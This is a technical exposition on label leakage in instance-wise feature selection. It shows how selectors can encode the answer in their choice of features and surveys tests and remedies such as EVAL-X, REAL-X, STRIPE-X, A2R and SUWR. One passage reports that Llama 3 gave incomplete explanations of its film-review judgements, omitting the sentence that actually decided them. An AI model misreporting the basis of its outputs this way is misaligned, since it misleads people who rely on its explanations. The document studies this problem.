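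A milder kind of leakage happens when one feature determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means a heart scan would help predict death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image, then keep only that image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so accuracy doesn't drop, but the explanation omits a test that mattered for every patient.

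### Scoring a selection with an independent predictor

EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues propose, uses a predictor that can't learn a code because it never trains with the selector. It trains on rows in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the row's contents. These random masks contain no information about the class, so the predictor has to learn what the visible values imply. It then predicts the answer from the features that the selector under test has kept. In the smallest example, it would have learned that x_1 = 5 is equally common in both classes, and its accuracy would be 50%.

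The remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test doesn't have this protection. It trains a new model on rows the selector has masked, so the new model can also learn to infer the answer from which features were selected.

EVAL-X has a weakness when the selection is very small. A random mask over 784 pixels leaves about 392 visible and almost never just one, so the test predictor has to extrapolate when it scores a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on data with only 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X's scores were lower than the separate models' by at most 0.027 in AUROC. The best method still ranked first, but on one dataset the two lowest-ranked methods, L2X and INVASE, swapped places. There is no such check for data with hundreds of features.

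### REAL-X

REAL-X uses the same idea in training. Its predictor trains only on randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to keep the few features that let the predictor do best. To check that any improvement comes from the random masking, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which is similar but trains the selector and predictor together.

They first tested the methods on three artificial datasets in which the sign of x_11 determines which other features matter, as in tasks E1 to E3. The AUROC columns are for the first dataset.

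| Method | How often it selected x_11 (three datasets) | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3%, 31.2%, 61.5% | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| INVASE | 41.1%, 47.2%, 37.6% | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| BASE-X | 35.0%, 24.5%, 27.2% | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.782 | 0.774 |

INVASE had the best AUROC when evaluated with its own predictor but the worst when evaluated with EVAL-X. REAL-X always selected x_11, though it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE (10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3%).

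The gaps were much larger on handwritten digits. A network that received every pixel was 97.8% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the ten digits with 96% accuracy from one pixel per image, while EVAL-X did no better than guessing from the same pixel. Extrapolation may account for some of the drop, but the brightness of one pixel carries far too little information to explain 96% accuracy. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting only a few pixels or none.

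Jethani and colleagues tuned the methods in a way that made leakage more likely. For each method, they chose the setting that kept the fewest features while staying within 5% of the full network's accuracy, and a selection that encodes the answer does best by that standard. But many users would choose the same way, since they want short explanations that don't reduce accuracy.

The last test used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. With their own predictors, all the methods were at least 73% accurate. Under EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, all close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. They saw the selections in random order and could give ties. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is the best, followed by BASE-X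 at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

The radiologists' clear preference shows that REAL-X selects regions a doctor would look at, mostly the edges of the heart. It can't show whether the choice among those regions also reveals the answer. Determining that requires a definition of what counts as revealing it.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues use the word "encoding" for any case where the selection adds information about the answer beyond the selected values. Let v be a set of features and a their values. A selector encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

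P(y | x_v = a, the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

In the smallest example, half of all rows with x_1 = 5 belong to class A, but all of those for which the selector kept x_1 do, so the selection encodes information about the class that the value 5 doesn't provide. A selector doesn't encode if it keeps the same features for every row, or if the selected values determine the selection. For example, if a gene is high only in class A and the selector keeps it whenever it is high, the gene's high value already reveals the class. Being able to guess the class from the mask alone therefore doesn't prove leakage.

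Their main example has three fair coins, a, b and c, each worth 0 or 1. If c is 1, the answer y equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, y equals b with probability 0.9. One selector keeps whichever of a or b matters and hides c, like the selectors that leave out troponin.

Someone who saw only that a = 1 would give y = 1 a probability of 70%, because a matters half the time and doesn't help otherwise. But this selector keeps a only when it matters, so y equals a in 90% of the cases where it keeps a. The difference between 70% and 90% is the encoding, which accuracy doesn't measure because the best guess is the same either way. EVAL-X can detect part of it if the score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, where higher is better.

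Puli and colleagues show that only selections without encoding can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. But if a limit on the number of features puts that score out of reach, an encoding selector can beat an honest one. Their own test, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about y in the choice of v, given the selected values)

The scores below follow from these formulas, with the α of 20 that they use.

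| Selected coins | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Whichever of a and b matters | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding selector above both selectors that always keep the same coin, and STRIPE-X ranks it last. With two equally common classes, a selection that does not encode the answer cannot score below −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. ROAR gives the encoding selector a perfect score because the coins that selector leaves out do not help predict y.

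REAL-X fails this stricter test. In one experiment, each image has four patches, and a colour patch determines which of two animal pictures supplies the label. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it kept the relevant animal and hid the colour for every image. Its random masks prevent arbitrary codes like height and hair colour, but its selector can still use hidden features to choose which feature to show. Puli and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Llama 3, a language model, to list the words behind its judgement of a film review. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but omitted the sentence that showed which adjective described the film.

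STRIPE-X's guarantee holds only if α is large enough. A fainter leak needs a larger α, so no single value detects every encoding selector. STRIPE-X also depends on trained models for both of its terms, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in those models can reverse a ranking.

### When selector and predictor lock onto a poor choice

Joint training can also produce bad selections when the selector isn't encoding the answer in its choice of features. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, study models that select a sentence from a review and predict the rating from it. Suppose the first of two sentences is more informative, but the selector starts out choosing the second. The predictor trains on second sentences and does badly on first ones, so the selector gets a lower loss by continuing to choose the second. They illustrate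 this with the following losses.

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector chooses sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector chooses sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1, but when the loss is 2, neither network can reduce it by changing alone. Gradual change doesn't help either. If the selector chose each sentence half the time, the loss would be 10.5 with one predictor and 6 with the other, both higher than 2. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, once the predictor has adapted to the selector, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities, so it can have low points at the extremes and higher values between them.

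To provoke the problem, researchers added a comma or full stop to the start of the first sentence in beer reviews, with the choice of mark matching the rating 80% of the time. On ratings of aroma, the standard joint method then selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, although human readers had marked it as relevant in only 0.5%. It still predicted the rating with 83.3% accuracy. The researchers' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, and penalises disagreement between the two predictors. A2R was 85.8% accurate and selected the first sentence in 29.8% of reviews. Overlap with the passages that people had marked, measured by F1, rose from 0.03 to 0.53.

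A selector that always chooses the first sentence doesn't encode anything, because its choice never varies. Its STRIPE-X penalty would be zero, but it would still be a poor guide to the review. A2R doesn't prevent encoding, because its selector and predictors still train together.

### Two classes of digit from one cell

NGSLL separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 99.4% accuracy using one active cell out of 49, while an ordinary deep network using the whole image scored 99.2%. This is the result that most needs explaining. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on squared weights, scored 52.6% with its largest weight alone, little better than guessing. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Yoshikawa and Iwata trained ridge regression on all 49 cells and then discarded the other 48 weights. A model trained on one cell from the start might do better.

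Here the second channel accounts for the result. The brightness of a cell is never negative, and the model has no intercept. With one active cell, the output is the brightness times the weight, so its sign is the sign of the weight:

positive weight → digits 5–9; negative weight → digits 0–4

The cell's brightness affects how confident the prediction is but not which class it favours, unless the cell is blank. The network that generates the weight receives the full image, so it can classify the digit, choose any cell with ink in it and give its weight the right sign. Yoshikawa and Iwata make a similar point when they write that a correct prediction requires the weights on the inked pixels to have the sign of the image's label.

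Simple algebra shows that the weight's sign decides the class, but it is an inference that the selected cell isn't informative. NGSLL may have learned to choose cells that distinguish the digits, although nothing in its training required it to. A researcher could test this by training a predictor on only the position and brightness of one randomly chosen cell, then giving it the cells that NGSLL selects. If the predictor did much worse than 99.4%, the rest of the accuracy would have come from the selection or the weight. The experiment would be easy, with 49 cells and 55,000 training images.

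### Four classes from one gene

LSPIN scored 90.3% on TOX-171, which has four classes and 5,748 genes, while selecting a median of one gene per row. Its predictor uses the same weights for every row, so the weights can't reveal a row's class. But the predictor is nonlinear and receives each row with the unselected genes set to zero, so it can easily learn to infer the class from which gene was selected.

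Other figures fit this explanation. REAL-X, whose predictor can't learn an arbitrary code, used a median of 42 genes in the same comparison and was 77.7% accurate. A selector that leaks the answer is a classifier with access to all the genes, so it should be about as accurate as a good ordinary network. Jiang and colleagues tuned an ordinary network on TOX-171, and it reached 94.5% accuracy.

LSPIN's result on TOX-171 could also have arisen without leakage. Each class might have a marker gene that is high in that class and low in the others, in which case one gene per row would be enough to identify the class. Something similar may explain why L2X was 88.5% accurate on the newsgroup dataset BASEHOCK with a single word per post, since one word can easily reveal a topic. No published test seems to settle whether LSPIN's selections leak the answer on TOX-171, so leakage here is an inference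 from the numbers.

Testing accuracy alone might not show whether the selection reveals the answer either. Suppose a simpler dataset has two classes and 100 genes, each of which indicates the right class in 55% of rows. A selector that has inferred the class from the whole row can nearly always find a gene that indicates the right class in that row. An independent predictor would then be right almost every time, even though it would give its answers a probability of only 55%. With 5,748 genes, the selector would have even more genes to choose from.

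The deciding test would compare those two figures:

1. For each gene, use all the training rows, whether or not LSPIN selected the gene for them, to estimate how likely each class is at each value.
2. For each test row, predict the class from the selected gene and its value, and record the estimated probability.
3. Compare the average probability of the predicted classes with the share of predictions that are right.

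If the selection adds no information about the class, predictions with an estimated probability of 60% should be right about 60% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the choice of gene has added information, which is encoding by the definition of Puli and colleagues. When a row has several selected genes, the probability must be estimated from all of them together. The main difficulty is the small sample, because with 136 training rows some of the 5,748 genes will seem to predict the class by chance.

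### Support vector machines and k-means on masked data

Yang and colleagues respond to the suspicion of leakage with a test on handwritten digits rather than genes. If the selected pixels are informative in themselves, other simple methods should be able to use them. They set all unselected pixels to zero and gave the masked images to a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and to k-means, which groups similar images without using labels.

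| Method | Own accuracy | Support vector machine | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPIN | 98.45% | 98.43% | 97.99% |
| LLSPIN | 98.26% | 98.22% | 97.50% |
| L2X | 89.11% | 94.18% | 89.56% |
| REAL-X | 96.95% | 94.04% | 87.94% |
| INVASE | 85.07% | 69.67% | 43.02% |
| TabNet | 96.79% | 54.42% | 43.22% |

On complete images, k-means reached only about 55%, so masking brought a large improvement. But masked images still show which pixels were selected. In the smallest example, every original row is (5, 5), so k-means would have nothing to separate. After masking, the rows are (5, 0) and (0, 5), and both methods would sort them perfectly. Masks that only leak the answer would therefore get a perfect score on this test. The L2X result supports this, because L2X did well with both methods even though Jethani and colleagues had found that it encoded digits in a single pixel.

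The test rules out a code so intricate that only LSPIN's own predictor could decode it. Ruling out simple codes too would require training the support vector machine on randomly masked images, as in EVAL-X, before giving it LSPIN's selections. The diversity score doesn't rule out simple codes either, because a code for the classes gives each class its own selection.

Yang and colleagues also look at which pixels each method selects. They suspect that TabNet encodes the answer in its selection because it often selects blank background, whereas LLSPIN mostly selects inked pixels. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems because, if blank pixels have the value zero, opening a gate on one doesn't change the predictor's input. LLSPIN could then encode the answer only through its choice of inked pixels.

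Their artificial data provide better evidence in LSPIN's favour. On E1, LSPIN's F1 score for finding the right features was 0.98. If the true features include x_11, as they do for Jethani and colleagues, a selector that always hid x_11 could score at most about 0.86, so LSPIN must have kept it for most rows. On E2, LSPIN scored 0.86, which could mean that it always hid x_11 and made no other mistakes, but other mistakes could give the same score. Both tasks have only 11 features, so the results are weak evidence about how LSPIN would perform on a table with thousands of genes.

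### Similarity penalties and noisy gates

LSPIN's optional penalty makes similar rows use similar gates. This rules out codes that change erratically between near-identical rows, but it does little against a code with one selection per class. Rows of the same class tend to resemble each other, so giving them all the same selection keeps the penalty low. With the penalty, the support vector machine still scored 98.42% on LSPIN's masked digits. Yang and colleagues didn't use the penalty on TOX-171, so it can't have affected that result.

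The noise in LSPIN's gates probably helps more. Even a firmly closed gate opens in about 16% of training steps, so on TOX-171 the gates of roughly 900 unselected genes would be partly open at each step. The predictor is therefore trained on some genes the selector hasn't chosen, which should make it harder for the two to develop a code. But those gates open only slightly, to an average of 0.04 over all steps, while a selected gene's gate is close to 1. The predictor could still learn to recognise the selected gene, and Yang and colleagues remove the noise after training, when a code would be easiest to read.

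### Predictors and selectors that can't share a code

Training the predictor on random masks, as in REAL-X, gives the strongest protection of these responses. It rules out any code that the two networks would have to agree on. But the selector can still use hidden features to decide which visible feature to keep, as in the examples of the animal pictures and the 100 genes.

Preventing that as well requires restricting what the selector can use. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), which starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector receives only the features it has already revealed and either stops or reveals more. It can't hide a feature again. In the example with the three coins, the selector would have to reveal c before it could choose between a and b,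 so c would appear in the explanation. The method provably leaks no information, but its explanations are longer because they must include every feature that influenced the selection.

Neither method stops the weights from revealing the class if the hypernetwork that generates them has access to the full row. A random mask in front of NGSLL's linear model would not prevent this, because the sign of the remaining weight would still give the class. The weight generator would have to receive only the selected features, and the selector would have to follow a rule like SUWR's. The prediction could then no longer depend on anything hidden from the reader, although the weights could still misdescribe how the output responds to the selected features.

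A check that takes less work is to keep the generated weights and apply them to the feature values of other rows, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues do for their entropy penalty. With one active cell, NGSLL would fail this check completely, because substituting the brightness from any other image could never change a prediction from 0–4 to 5–9. The check would also detect the leak in the smallest example, where replacing one row's 5 with another row's 5 leaves every prediction unchanged.
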